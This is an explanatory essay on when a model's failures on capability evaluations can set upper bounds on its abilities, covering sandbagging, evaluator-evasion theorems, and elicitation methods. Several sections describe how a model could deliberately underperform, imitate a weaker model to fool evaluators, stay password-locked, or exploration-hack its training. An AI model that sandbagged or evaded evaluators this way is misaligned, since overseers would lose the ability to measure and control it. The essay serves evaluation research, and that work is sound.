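# When a model's failures can bound what it is capable of

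## What must be assumed to infer inability from failure

Capability evaluations are tests that AI developers, government institutes and independent groups run on models to learn what the models can do. Many look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon, and developers use the results when deciding whether to release a model and with which safeguards. A failure is harder to interpret than a pass, yet much safety practice has rested on failures. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) observed in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* that developers relied mainly on inability arguments, which hold that a model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing.

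Suppose evaluators give a language model 50 capture-the-flag hacking tasks. In each task, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to read a hidden string, called the flag. The model captures no flags, and someone writes in a report that it cannot hack.

Performance is what the evaluators observed, here zero flags out of 50. Capability is what the model can do under specified conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also ties the word to "specific conditions". A lower bound is a level that the capability at least reaches, and an upper bound is a level that it does not exceed. If the model had captured 12 flags, the evaluators would have a lower bound, barring leaked answers or lucky guesses. "It cannot hack" is an upper bound, which is much harder to get. Elicitation is any procedure meant to bring out a model's best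 performance, such as better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or fine-tuning (further training on a comparatively small amount of data). The elicitation gap is the difference between the observed score and the score the same model would reach with better elicitation. If the model would have captured nine flags with better tools, the gap is nine. Sandbagging is when a model strategically performs worse on an evaluation than it could.

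### The premises

To get from zero flags to "it cannot hack", one needs at least the following:

1. The 50 tasks measure the ability to hack.
2. Nothing irrelevant to hacking blocked the model.
3. The model was trying.
4. The evaluators' elicitation was good enough.
5. The tasks, and the attempts at each, were numerous enough.
6. The conclusion reaches no further than the conditions of the test.

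Published lists group these assumptions differently. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, and Balesni and colleagues both treat sandbagging as one way elicitation can fall short. Sandbagging deserves a separate entry because additional ordinary elicitation may have no effect on it.

Capture-the-flag exercises are proxy tasks, test tasks that stand in for the real task of concern. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) base an inability argument for hacking on these exercises. They count the proxies as adequate if failure on them implies that the real-world danger is of no concern. Barnett and Thiergart explain that this requires success at the proxy to be necessary for success at the real task. If all 50 flags sit behind flaws in compiled programs, a model that is very bad with compiled programs may still be able to trick an employee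 into revealing a password, which its score doesn't measure. Goemans and colleagues also warn that evaluators under commercial pressure have a reason to pick tasks the model does badly on.

Models also fail for reasons unrelated to hacking. METR (2024), a research group that tests models for dangerous abilities, calls these "spurious" failures in its guidelines for evaluators. Its examples include agent code that accidentally cuts off the task instructions, broken tools, automatic scoring errors, refusals on ethical grounds, and a model that stops to wait for a confirmation nobody will send. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a tricky technical concept, have no obvious fix. METR wants evaluators to read the unsuccessful runs and either fix a spurious failure and rerun the task or count the run as a success. Sorting failures this way takes judgement, and METR described its categories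 as reasoned guesses that it had not confirmed by experiment.

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) makes a similar point about single items. One failure may come from unstable generation, ambiguous wording or trouble parsing the answer, so it does not yet show why the model failed. Fifty failures are better evidence than one only if they have separate causes, which they don't if a single bug kept the model from ever running a command.

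Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, would produce the same score of zero as real inability, so evaluators need evidence beyond the score. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release, an AI review of the model's reasoning helped METR judge that strategic underperformance was unlikely, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also raised METR's confidence that the measured capabilities were not misleading. This procedure seems sensible, but it makes the inference from failure to inability depend partly on the developer's word.

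How good the elicitation has to be depends on who might misuse the model. Goemans and colleagues accept limited elicitation effort when the concern is an unsophisticated attacker. For a sophisticated one, they want state-of-the-art elicitation, with tools, fine-tuning and a scaffold (software around the model that gives it tools, memory or a loop of steps) that evaluators keep improving until further changes help little. Barnett and Thiergart also consider harm that a model might do on its own. No human attacker sets the standard in that case, so evaluators need to come close to the model's true limit. In 2024 they found it unclear how anyone could justify claiming to have done that.

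A model can also fail by chance at tasks it sometimes completes. If it succeeds at one attempt in a hundred, it will fail 50 independent attempts about 60% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). Trying each task once therefore cannot rule out rare successes, although a run of failures does give an upper confidence limit on the success rate. Similar tasks also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction, which divides the number of test items by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family of similar items and ρ is the correlation of results within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 50 tasks provide roughly as much information as 26 independent ones.

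### Four things "it cannot" may mean

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited academic papers that evaluate language models and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" as a category rather than about the models tested. Among full-text articles on reasoning models, which can work through intermediate steps before they answer, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. They argue that a capability claim that omits the elicitation conditions is a claim about a testing configuration. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, say such a claim should specify the system's identity (name, version, whether it is a fine-tuned variant) and its operational context (settings, tools, inference budget).

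With that in mind, "it cannot hack" may be any of four claims.

The claim that a model cannot hack may mean that it cannot do so under a particular setup, meaning a given version, prompt, set of tools and number of attempts. Fifty failures under that setup nearly establish this. The remaining doubt is mostly about luck, since the model might capture a flag in another run of the same setup.

It may mean that nobody can get these weights to hack within a stated budget of money, time, data and skill. (The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they are what a thief would steal or an open release would publish.) Safety decisions usually need something like this claim, because attackers have limited budgets too. METR's guidelines address it by asking evaluators to look for capabilities that someone could plausibly reach with a moderate amount of further work on the model,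 and to declare that they know of no easy way to improve its performance dramatically. The guidelines also suggest having another team try to beat the result, which is a direct check. But the evaluators' effort may not match the attacker's. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) describes a developer's evaluation as a lower bound, because a third party with a better scaffold or more compute can exceed it. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a state that fine-tunes a model on a private database of software vulnerabilities that no evaluator has seen.

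A much stronger claim is that no existing or future technique could ever get these weights to hack. This claim matters most for models whose weights are public, since nobody can recall them and people will keep applying new methods to them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) includes a limited version in its standard inability argument, which requires the system to stay incapable throughout the deployment window, even as it learns or people modify it. Without such a time limit, the claim starts to lose its meaning, because enough further training could teach almost any model to hack, and it is doubtful whether the result would still be the same model.

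The speaker may instead mean the developer's next model. That claim is a forecast, and the present model's failures do not settle it. According to Barnett and Thiergart, the forecast also needs precursor abilities that reliably appear before the dangerous one, a gap between the two wide enough for evaluators to notice, and a sound method for predicting how more compute and better algorithms turn into capability. METR made such a forecast in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It aggressively extrapolated the trend in how long a task models can complete over six months, and judged that further development would pose low risk for the threats it studied if trends held. The present model's failures contribute only one data point to such a trend. METR could not rule out a break in the trend, for instance from an algorithmic breakthrough.

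### How much a failure is worth

Failure can still be strong evidence of inability. Suppose that before the test there is a 50% chance that the model can hack, in whichever of these senses is at issue. Suppose also that, under the evaluators' procedure, 95% of models that can hack and are trying will pass, and a model that cannot hack never passes.

If 1,000 of 2,000 such models can hack, 950 of those pass the evaluation and 50 fail. All 1,000 of the others fail. So 50 of the 1,050 failures, or 4.8%, come from models that can hack. One failed evaluation therefore lowers the chance that the model can hack from 50% to 4.8%.

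Next, suppose 10% of the able models, or 100, fail on purpose whatever the evaluators do. The other 900 try, and the procedure misses 5% of them, or 45. In total, 145 able models fail alongside the 1,000 unable ones, so the chance that a model that fails is able is 145/1,145, or 12.7%. Better prompts and tools can reduce only the 45. Even if they worked every time on a willing model, the 100 deliberate failures would remain, so elicitation that does not overcome deliberate failure cannot bring the chance below 100/1,100, or 9.1%.

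Repeating the whole procedure does not help much either if the model may be sandbagging. Without sandbagging, a second independent run would cut 4.8% to about 0.25%. If sandbagging is possible, two runs still leave 9.3%, assuming that a model which sandbags once will do so again. Kaur argues more generally that if a model adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested, all the results depend on that strategy, so extra tests do not add up as independent evidence would. To get the figure under 1%, the evaluators need grounds other than the score for putting the chance of deliberate failure at about 1% or less.

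Kaur derives a general form of the same arithmetic for tests that try to draw harmful outputs from a model. A failure multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀), where q₁ is the chance that the procedure succeeds if the model has the ability and q₀ is the chance that it succeeds if the model lacks it. The hacking example sets q₀ to zero. If q₁ were 90% and q₀ were 85%, two rates that Kaur uses for illustration, a failure would lower the chance that the model has the ability only from 50% to 40%.

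The inference depends mostly on the 95% rate at which the procedure brings out an ability the model has, and that rate has to be measured. Kaur proposes measuring it on a positive control, a reference model known to have the ability. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost none publish the rate. The omission is serious because at a rate of 50%, even with no sandbagging, a failure would leave a 33% chance that the model can hack. METR also told evaluators to try their procedure on a reference model, and suggested a further check with a password-locked model, which is trained to show an ability only when the prompt contains a set password. Even a measured rate may be too high for the model under test, which may behave differently from the reference model once it infers that it is being tested.

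The starting probability that the model has the ability also matters. If the model's predecessor passed the same test, 90% may be a fairer starting point than 50%. A failure then lowers the probability to 31% if sandbagging is ruled out, or 57% if it is allowed for, and the sensible next step would be to look for a bug.

People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about which premises can be established, and this has led to four views. The first is that failures never set an upper bound, because someone may always find a better way to elicit the ability. The second is that failures do set a bound, but only on what a stated amount of effort can elicit from the model. The third is that a failure is evidence of inability only if the model tried and the conditions were fair. The fourth relies on the pattern of failures across easy and hard tasks, from which a statistical model can estimate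 how far the ability extends.

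## The view that failures never set an upper bound

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) states this view most directly. When a model completes a task, such as finding a class of security flaw, its success conclusively establishes a lower bound on its capability. A failure doesn't establish an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the elicitation was the best possible.

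A model that fails a task may later succeed if someone trains it further, finds a new way of interacting with it, or builds a better scaffold. Project Naptime, for example, sharply raised an existing model's scores at exploiting software flaws with a better scaffold. The model may also gain the missing ability through in-context learning, which means learning from material in the prompt without any change to its weights. If a model can carry out only some steps of a cyberattack, evaluators can hardly predict whether the right material in the prompt would enable it to do the rest. Barnett and Thiergart add that even a model that narrowly fails at every step might reach the required level this way.

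They call this limit fundamental: more thorough testing will not remove it as long as evaluators judge capability by observed behaviour.

The argument's strength depends on what "it cannot" means. It is very strong against the claim that no technique will ever get these weights to hack, but has little force against a claim about one particular setup, since a better scaffold is a different setup. Further training doesn't fit easily on the list, because it may teach the ability instead of revealing it.

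Barnett and Thiergart also make a large concession about the misuse of current models. To assess this risk, evaluators need to be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses, but they do not need to find everything the model could ever do. If better evaluators still cannot get the model to help with an attack, it is reasonable to assume that the attackers cannot either. Evaluators can have advantages such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to fine-tune it, but these disappear if someone steals or publishes the weights. Amateurs are easy to outdo, but evaluators cannot easily tell whether they are better than states, whose abilities are classified. Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 fell short of this standard.

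Still, their concession is an upper bound drawn from failures. It limits what a given set of attackers can get out of the model, and the second view builds on limits of this kind. The claim that failures never set an upper bound then applies only to the model's full potential, which matters most if the model might cause harm on its own. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a misaligned system might use abilities that human evaluators failed to find, and that fine-tuning cannot bring out superhuman abilities because humans have no examples to train on. The point about fine-tuning is true of training on demonstrations, but training by trial and error needs only a way to recognise success, such as a captured flag. Trial and error would not help with kinds of attack that nobody has thought to test.

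### Mahran's partition theory

Barnett and Thiergart argue mostly that someone could always have tried harder. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, makes an argument about what evaluators can perceive, which would hold however hard they pressed the model.

The theory treats the model and its evaluator alike, as agents that receive inputs and produce replies. Each agent can tell some inputs apart internally but not others, and its partition groups together the inputs it cannot tell apart. One agent is at least as sharp as another if it separates every pair of inputs that the other separates. Often neither is sharper, because each draws distinctions that the other misses.

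Mahran then assumes one axiom, that an agent's behaviour depends on the input only through what the agent perceives. In symbols, behaviour is E(P(s)), where P turns the input s into a percept and E turns the percept into a reply. So an agent must give the same reply to any two inputs in the same group. (The axiom rules out memory between tests. Where a model samples its replies at random, Mahran counts the random seed as part of the input.)

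Two theorems follow, and they point in opposite directions. Mahran calls them "emulation from above" and "detection from below".

If the model is at least as sharp as the evaluator, each of the model's groups lies inside one of the evaluator's groups, so the model can work out which of the evaluator's groups an input belongs to. It can then ignore its extra distinctions and reply exactly as an agent with only the evaluator's distinctions would.

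A model can easily ignore a difference it detects between two inputs, but it cannot act on a difference it does not detect. If it cannot tell two inputs apart, it has to give both the same reply, and when no single reply is acceptable for both, it must fail on at least one of them.

Mahran defines the echo test to compare the model's distinctions with the evaluator's. The evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply it cannot tell apart from that input. If the model passes on every input, it can tell apart any inputs that the evaluator can. Mahran proves that no other test the evaluator can grade certifies more about the model's distinctions.

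Four inputs are enough to see this at work. Let them be four log-in programs. Program 1 is sound, program 2 mishandles memory, program 3 accepts wrong passwords, and program 4 has both flaws. The evaluator notices password flaws but not memory flaws. To the evaluator, programs 1 and 2 look the same, and so do programs 3 and 4. Here is how four different models might reply in the echo test:

| Model | Reply to 1 | Reply to 2 | Reply to 3 | Reply to 4 | Result |
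|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices both flaws, hides that it notices memory flaws | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | Passes all |
| Notices only password flaws | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | Passes all |
| Notices only memory flaws | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Fails at 3 and 4 |
| Notices both flaws, pretends to miss password flaws | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Fails at 3 and 4 |

A pass proves that the model notices password flaws, which sets a lower bound on the distinctions it can make. The pass doesn't set an upper bound, because a model that also notices memory flaws can give the same replies as one that doesn't.

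A failure is just as ambiguous. The model that notices only memory flaws cannot tell program 1 from program 3, so it has to fail at one of them. The model that pretends fails even though it could have passed. By Mahran's result, a failure therefore proves that a distinction is missing only if the model cooperates, meaning that it knows how the evaluator perceives the inputs and passes whenever its own distinctions allow. An evaluator who took failure as a sign of concealment would do even worse, accusing the model that honestly misses password flaws and clearing the model that is hiding what it knows about memory.

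The floor is set by the evaluator's own sharpness, so a sharper evaluator raises it but better prompts for the model do not. Suppose the evaluator learns to notice memory flaws. A model that replies 1, 1, 3, 3 now fails at programs 2 and 4. But the honest model that notices only password flaws gives the same replies and so fails at the same two programs. The evaluator still cannot tell which of the two is concealing something.

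Mahran generalises this to exact imitation. If a model reproduces a weaker model's behaviour on every input, no evaluator who relies on behaviour can tell the two apart, because both give the same reply to each input. Asking follow-up questions or adapting the tests to earlier answers does not help, because the imitation covers those inputs too. Evaluators would have to change the model itself, for instance by fine-tuning it or adding noise to its weights, or find a source of information that the model does not control. Mahran concludes that a safety argument based on behaviour alone has to assume the model's cooperation.

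A model that imitated a harmless one on every input would be harmless for as long as it did so. The dangerous case is a model that imitates weakness on the inputs evaluators try and behaves differently on others. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about a model's values. If a model can recognise an evaluation, different hidden dispositions may produce identical behaviour on any finite test and diverge outside it. In practice, tests need to resemble real use closely enough that the model cannot tell them apart, and Mahran's theorem does not address whether they do.

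Mahran's sense of what a model "can" do is also very broad. The theorem guarantees that a rule exists for turning percepts into the right replies. Mahran acknowledges that computing the rule is a further ability, which the theory leaves out. To pass for a particular weaker model on 1,000 questions, a model would have to know which questions the weaker one gets wrong and what wrong answers it gives to them. That is hard, and the fine-tuned models Mahran cites managed it only approximately. But faking a score of zero is much easier, because the model only has to fail in a believable way.

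If a model imitated a weaker one imperfectly, its mistakes would not necessarily give it away. Mahran points out that any set of replies is what some honest agent would produce. An evaluator therefore needs an independent idea of how a weak but honest model would answer before calling a pattern of replies suspicious.

The theory has a more serious limitation when applied to language models. A model that cannot distinguish two programs that need different attacks will fail against at least one of them, but being able to distinguish them does not mean it knows how to attack either. Mahran counts every route from input to reply as perception, including copying, so a program that only repeats its input counts as making every possible distinction. Language models can usually repeat their prompts, so by this definition they are hardly ever less sharp than their evaluators, and detection from below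 rarely applies to them. Their wrong answers are then failures of competence, which the theory barely covers.

The theorem on imitation is less alarming than it sounds, because under the same definition the program that repeats its input also "can" imitate any agent, including an expert hacker. So the theorem gives no reason to suspect that any particular model is hiding an ability. But it does establish that behaviour alone cannot distinguish a perfect imitation of inability from actual inability.

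### What a finite number of queries can certify

Tests also cover only some of the cases a claim is about. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) ask when results on the tested cases can support a conclusion about all of them. Their answer depends on whether the conclusion concerns an average or every case.

A model's average success rate is easy to estimate when evaluators can draw tasks at random from a known distribution. As the sample grows, its average score approaches the average over the whole distribution, however the model works internally. A standard inequality shows that 738 random tasks are enough to estimate the average success rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. If a model fails all 50 tasks in a random sample, evaluators can say with 95% confidence that its average success rate over the distribution is below 5.8%.

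That is an upper bound derived entirely from failures, so it is a counterexample to the view that failures never set one. It applies only to the model's performance as tested. It does not limit what the model could do with better elicitation, or with more effort if it was not trying.

Wu and colleagues extend the guarantee to several environments at once, such as hospital networks and bank networks. In the worst case, the number of samples grows in proportion to the number of environments, m. If the environments overlap, evaluators can do better by drawing all their tasks from one common distribution q and reweighting each result according to how common that task is in each environment. The cost then depends on V, the smallest value that the best choice of q can give to the largest of the distances

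χ²(pᵢ, q) = average under q of (pᵢ/q − 1)²,

where pᵢ is the distribution of tasks in environment i. To estimate every environment's average to within ε, with a probability δ of error, it is enough to draw on the order of (1 + V) × log(m/δ)/ε² tasks.

Suppose 75% of tasks in hospitals are web tasks and 25% are password tasks, and banks have the reverse. An even mixture of the two gives V = 0.5 × 0.5² + 0.5 × (−0.5)² = 0.25, so covering both takes little more effort than covering one. If m environments have no tasks in common, V is m − 1 and covering them together saves no effort.

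Claims about every case are much harder. An average can be excellent while a handful of errors remain, and for some purposes a handful is too many. Wu and colleagues prove that black-box queries, in which evaluators see only inputs and outputs, cannot in general count such errors. Their theorem covers inputs that are strings of n bits and models that are logic circuits of limited size. If an evaluator makes T queries and

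T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2^(n−2),

then no strategy can estimate the number of errors to within M, with a success probability of two thirds, for every circuit in the class.

The proof uses a fair coin toss to decide whether the model makes no errors or errs on one run of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs, placed at random. Under the stated condition, the evaluator's queries miss the run with probability at least 3/4. When they do, the evaluator sees no errors in either case, and no estimate can be within M of both possible error counts, 0 and 2M + 1. So whatever the evaluator answers, it will be wrong with probability at least 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, which is more than the 1/3 that the guarantee allows.

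There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit inputs. If M is 1,000, even 137 million queries are not enough to reliably distinguish a model with no errors from one with 2,001. This is consistent with the result on averages, because 2,001 errors across all inputs is a rate of fewer than two in a billion.

Wu and colleagues present this as a result about errors hidden in a good record. Someone who wants an upper bound on a dangerous ability worries instead about successes hidden in a record of failures. Applying the theorem to that case is an inference, and it only partly works.

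The counting is the same if 1 marks a success instead of an error, so a run of 2,001 successes is just as hard to find. But the proof also has to show that a small circuit can produce the hidden run. This is easy for errors, because the circuit can check whether the input lies between two numbers and give a wrong answer if it does. It is harder for successes, because the circuit has to solve the task on those inputs.

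The inference holds if the model already has the full ability, because a small addition can check for a trigger and make the model fail everywhere else, as in a password-locked model. A model that lacks the general ability would have to store the hidden answers one by one, and the storage it needs grows with the number of answers. A few stored answers could still matter, for example a memorised attack on a widely used program. If the model has a partial ability and is trying, its successes should be concentrated among easy or familiar tasks, where evaluators can look for them. The theorem is therefore a good reason to doubt that failures can rule out a locked ability, but it gives little reason to expect scattered, undetectable successes in a model that is trying.

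If evaluators cannot find 2,001 successes with 137 million queries, an outside attacker who can only send queries and knows no more than they do will not reliably find them with that many either. The danger comes from someone who knows the trigger, or from a model that can recognise it.

The theorem is also about the worst case in a large class of circuits. For some narrower classes, a few tests are enough. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which report whether the number of ones in a chosen set of positions is odd or even. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so if the model is known to compute some parity function, 20 random inputs will expose a wrong one in all but about one case in a million. A wrong parity function is also right on exactly half the inputs, so its successes could not be limited to a few inputs that tests could easily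 miss. Wu and colleagues expect similar impossibility results to hold for neural networks, but they have not proved them. How much a real language model's failures on tested tasks reveal about untested ones is still an empirical question.

### Upper bounds from a network's design

Parity functions are easy to test because the evaluator knows something about the model besides its answers. Proofs about network architecture use this kind of knowledge to set upper bounds without relying on any failures.

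Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what a transformer can compute if it has to answer immediately. With realistic numerical precision, it can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are those that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. Because the number of layers doesn't grow with the input, the transformer can't carry out a long chain of steps that each depend on the one before. For example, it probably can't follow five cups through a long series of shuffles.

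This bound covers every possible setting of the weights, so neither fine-tuning nor sandbagging affects it. But the bound is only probable, because although the network provably stays within TC⁰, the claim that the cup problem lies outside it is a conjecture. In August 2026 Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed as an open question whether TC⁰ equals P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Conjectures like these can turn out to be false. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about the difficulty of certain logic problems, according to Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026).

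The bound loosens when a model can write out intermediate steps, as current reasoning models do. The model can read back what it has written, so the text serves as its memory. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much this adds. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can follow the cups. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) treats this example as permutations of five elements. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. With no limit on steps, they can simulate any computer program.

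A transformer with a given limit on its number of steps still can't solve every problem. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that letting this limit grow even slightly faster with input length makes more problems solvable. For example, transformers that take about n^1.01 steps on an input of length n can solve some problems that no transformer can solve in a number of steps proportional to n. Changing the network can also change which problems it can solve. *Looped Transformers* (2026) explains that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC⁰ when given blank tokens as workspace, but can solve problems in larger classes when its layers are run repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer inputs.

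This rules out very little that matters for safety decisions. A model that may reason at length and run other programs is limited only by how much computation it is allowed, and a bound that excludes nothing in P does not exclude hacking. These proofs also don't show that a trained model has any particular ability, because they concern what some setting of the weights could do, and training may never find that setting.

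### Failures as evidence

Someone who accepts all these impossibility results can still treat a failure as evidence. Logic textbooks have long listed the "argument from ignorance" as a fallacy. It infers that something is false because nobody has shown it to be true. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) argues that some versions of it are legitimate probabilistic reasoning, and that the textbook examples are merely weak. The strength of such an argument depends on how likely the search was to find the thing if it existed.

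Barnett and Thiergart claim too much when they say that a failure is not, on its own, strong evidence that a model lacks an ability. Their reasons give far better support to their other claim, that failures cannot establish an upper bound. If a procedure brings out an ability in 95% of the models that have it, a failure under that procedure is strong evidence that the ability is missing, even though nobody can prove that no better procedure exists.

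A failure is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability when the model might be sandbagging, but it is still evidence. In the earlier example, where 100 of 2,000 models fail on purpose, a failure lowers the chance that a model can hack from 50% to 12.7%. It also raises the chance that the model is deliberately hiding the ability from 5% to 8.7% (100 of the 1,145 that fail). This second change can easily distract from the first.

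*Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* recounts how Earl Warren of California told a congressional hearing in February 1942 that the lack of sabotage by Japanese-Americans was the most ominous sign of all, because it suggested that they were waiting for the right moment. A lack of sabotage may make a secret, well-timed plot a larger share of the remaining possibilities, but it still makes sabotage as a whole less likely. An evaluator who took a model's failures as proof that it was hiding its abilities would be making the same mistake.

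A discussion titled *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* distinguishes a strict guarantee from a probabilistic forecast, either of which people may want from evaluations. The guarantee would be close to a mathematical proof and would hold even against future elicitation techniques. With the forecast, developers would treat a model differently if, say, the 95% upper limit of its estimated capability crossed an agreed threshold. The impossibility results rule out the guarantee, at least from behaviour alone, but not the forecast. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound, though only for particular models in a particular deployment.

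Barnett and Thiergart's best answer is that a rate like 95% may not hold for a new model, even if evaluators have measured it on reference models, because the new model may need techniques that nobody tried on the old ones. That is a good reason to use a wider range of rates. Suppose evaluators know only that the rate lies between 50% and 95%, with every value equally likely. If the model is trying, a failure still lowers the chance that it can hack from 50% to about 22%.

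## The view that failures limit what a stated effort can extract

A developer's decision to release a model depends on how much particular people, or the model acting on its own, will get out of it in a given deployment. The developer rarely needs to know the most that anyone could ever get out of it. Suppose a company wants its website to offer the model that captured no flags. The company can monitor use there and withdraw the model at any time. If it mainly worries about amateurs with $1,000 and a few weeks to spend, it has to show that such people won't manage a serious attack with the model's help before the next review. It doesn't have to account for an elicitation technique invented ten years later.

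Claims that a model is unable to do something are limited in scope. *Toward safety cases for AI scheming* accepts inability arguments that are "limited to a given deployment setting", and its example covers one year of deployment. Even the UK's AI Security Institute, which wants evaluators to test models at the upper limit of their abilities, describes the goal in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* as finding out what people can use the models to achieve.

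### What evaluators are trying to bound

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, divides a capability evaluation into four steps. For hacking, they might go like this:

1. Choose a risk metric, such as the number of hospital networks that users break into with the model's help in a year.
2. Build a proxy task that resembles the real one or contains easier parts of it, such as the 50 capture-the-flag tasks.
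3. Elicit the model's best performance on the proxy task, to get an upper bound.
4. Extrapolate from that bound to a bound on the risk metric.

Better prompts and fine-tuning help only with the elicitation, and can't make up for a poor proxy task.

Redwood Research also separates two purposes of elicitation that people often conflate. "Human-bounding" elicitation puts an upper bound on what a person could achieve by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning the model. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation puts an upper bound on what the model might do if real use brings out behaviour that the tests did not. Evaluators use much the same techniques for both. They replace the untrusted person or model with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous, then measure the stand-in.

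When the worry is human attackers, a red team stands in for them. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who outnumber the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and are probably more skilled. If the contractors can't get an attack out of the model, the terrorists probably can't either. Barnett and Thiergart's concession about misuse relies on the same comparison. The comparison is less reassuring for ordinary cybercrime, where attackers may outnumber any red team by thousands and each may try something different.

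When the worry is about the model itself, evaluators have no labour or skills to compare. A model might underperform until it detects a real hospital network, and a red team can't easily imitate that. Evaluators instead try to produce a version of the model that performs the dangerous task as well as it can during the test. They then need to argue that this version performs at least as well as the original would in deployment.

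### The chain of claims behind elicitation

Redwood Research makes that argument for two methods. Evaluators can prompt a helpful-only model, which its developer has trained to comply with every request, or fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself. Prompting is more convenient because the same helpful-only model can be used for many evaluations.

The argument starts by listing three reasons a model may underperform. The first is an aversion to harm, which can survive helpful-only training. The second is imitation of humans. For example, a model asked to fool a detector that reads its internal activity may write what a person would answer instead of working out what would succeed. The third is sandbagging. The rest of the argument doesn't cover any reason missing from this list.

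Evaluators next claim that helpful-only training removes most of these behaviours. This is plausible for behaviour that appears across many tasks. A model with an aversion to harm will hold back on many kinds of dangerous requests, so a developer who includes some of them in the training will probably remove the aversion. But if a model sandbags only on attacks against power stations, helpful-only training may never include such a task, and the sandbagging will then remain.

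For sandbagging as selective as this, evaluators have two options. They can argue that it is unlikely, or they can train against it.

Redwood Research lists three kinds of evidence that sandbagging is unlikely. The model may be unable to think of sandbagging as a strategy, its scores may follow the trend set by smaller models, and it may do worse on hard problems than on easy ones, as an honest model would. When Redwood Research wrote this, it judged that models were only borderline capable of such reasoning, so the first kind of evidence weakens as models become more capable. The second kind applies only to abilities that normally improve smoothly, and many don't.

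A sandbagging model that fails only a few tasks may leave an odd-looking gap in its record, while one that fails many is working against engineers who are trying to make it better at those tasks. This dilemma is weakest where nobody knows how well a model should perform. Redwood Research, for example, says it has no idea how well a model should be able to manipulate its own internal activity, so a model could fake incompetence there without arousing suspicion.

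To train against sandbagging, evaluators fine-tune the model on some dangerous tasks and test it on others. This works only if a model that would sandbag on the test tasks would also sandbag on the training tasks. Splitting the tasks at random makes that likely when there are many of them, but dangerous tasks are often scarce. If evaluators split ten tasks evenly between training and testing, and the model sandbags on only one, that task has a 50% chance of landing in the test set, so the model would never be trained on it. If the model sandbags on three tasks, the chance that all three land in the test set is still about 8%.

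Evaluators may also deliberately make the training tasks different from the test tasks, because training on near-copies of the test could teach the ability instead of revealing it. When the tasks differ, the model can sandbag on the test tasks alone.

A model trained to imitate demonstrations may be able to tell its own text from someone else's. It could then imitate the demonstrations faithfully in training and go back to underperforming when it writes its own answers in the test. Redwood Research suggests splicing human passages into the model's text at irregular points, so that the model can't predict whose words come next. Another option is to drop demonstrations and reward the model for success.

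Whatever the training method, the training signal has to penalise underperformance. With demonstrations, the humans must be able to do the task as well as the model can. With human feedback, the graders must be able to recognise an attempt that falls short of the model's ability. People can compensate for some weakness by spending a week on something the model produces in five minutes, but only if they know what a good solution looks like. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, models checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did, so a model trained to copy the humans might do worse than one that used its own methods. Hacking is easier to grade, because a program can check whether the model captured the flag. Grading is much harder for an ability such as hiding messages in ordinary text, where humans may not guess which tricks suit the model.

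Finally, the training has to remove the underperformance it punishes. Redwood Research thinks this is likely when the model is following a simple line of reasoning, such as "I'm being evaluated, so I should do badly". A few examples may be enough to suppress it, much as a few examples can remove refusals. Several things could still go wrong:

- Demonstrations are expensive, and the evaluators may have too few.
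- Rare sandbagging adds so little to the average training error that training may leave it in place.
- The model may have an ability that training did not directly produce and cannot easily reach, such as learning from a month of experience held in its memory.
- When evaluators reward success, the model may avoid ever trying the strategies that would succeed, so there is nothing to reward. This is called exploration hacking.
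- A very capable model might interfere with the training itself.

If humans know a promising strategy, they can counter exploration hacking fairly simply by telling the model to try it and checking that it does. Otherwise, they again face the problem of tasks they can neither demonstrate nor grade.

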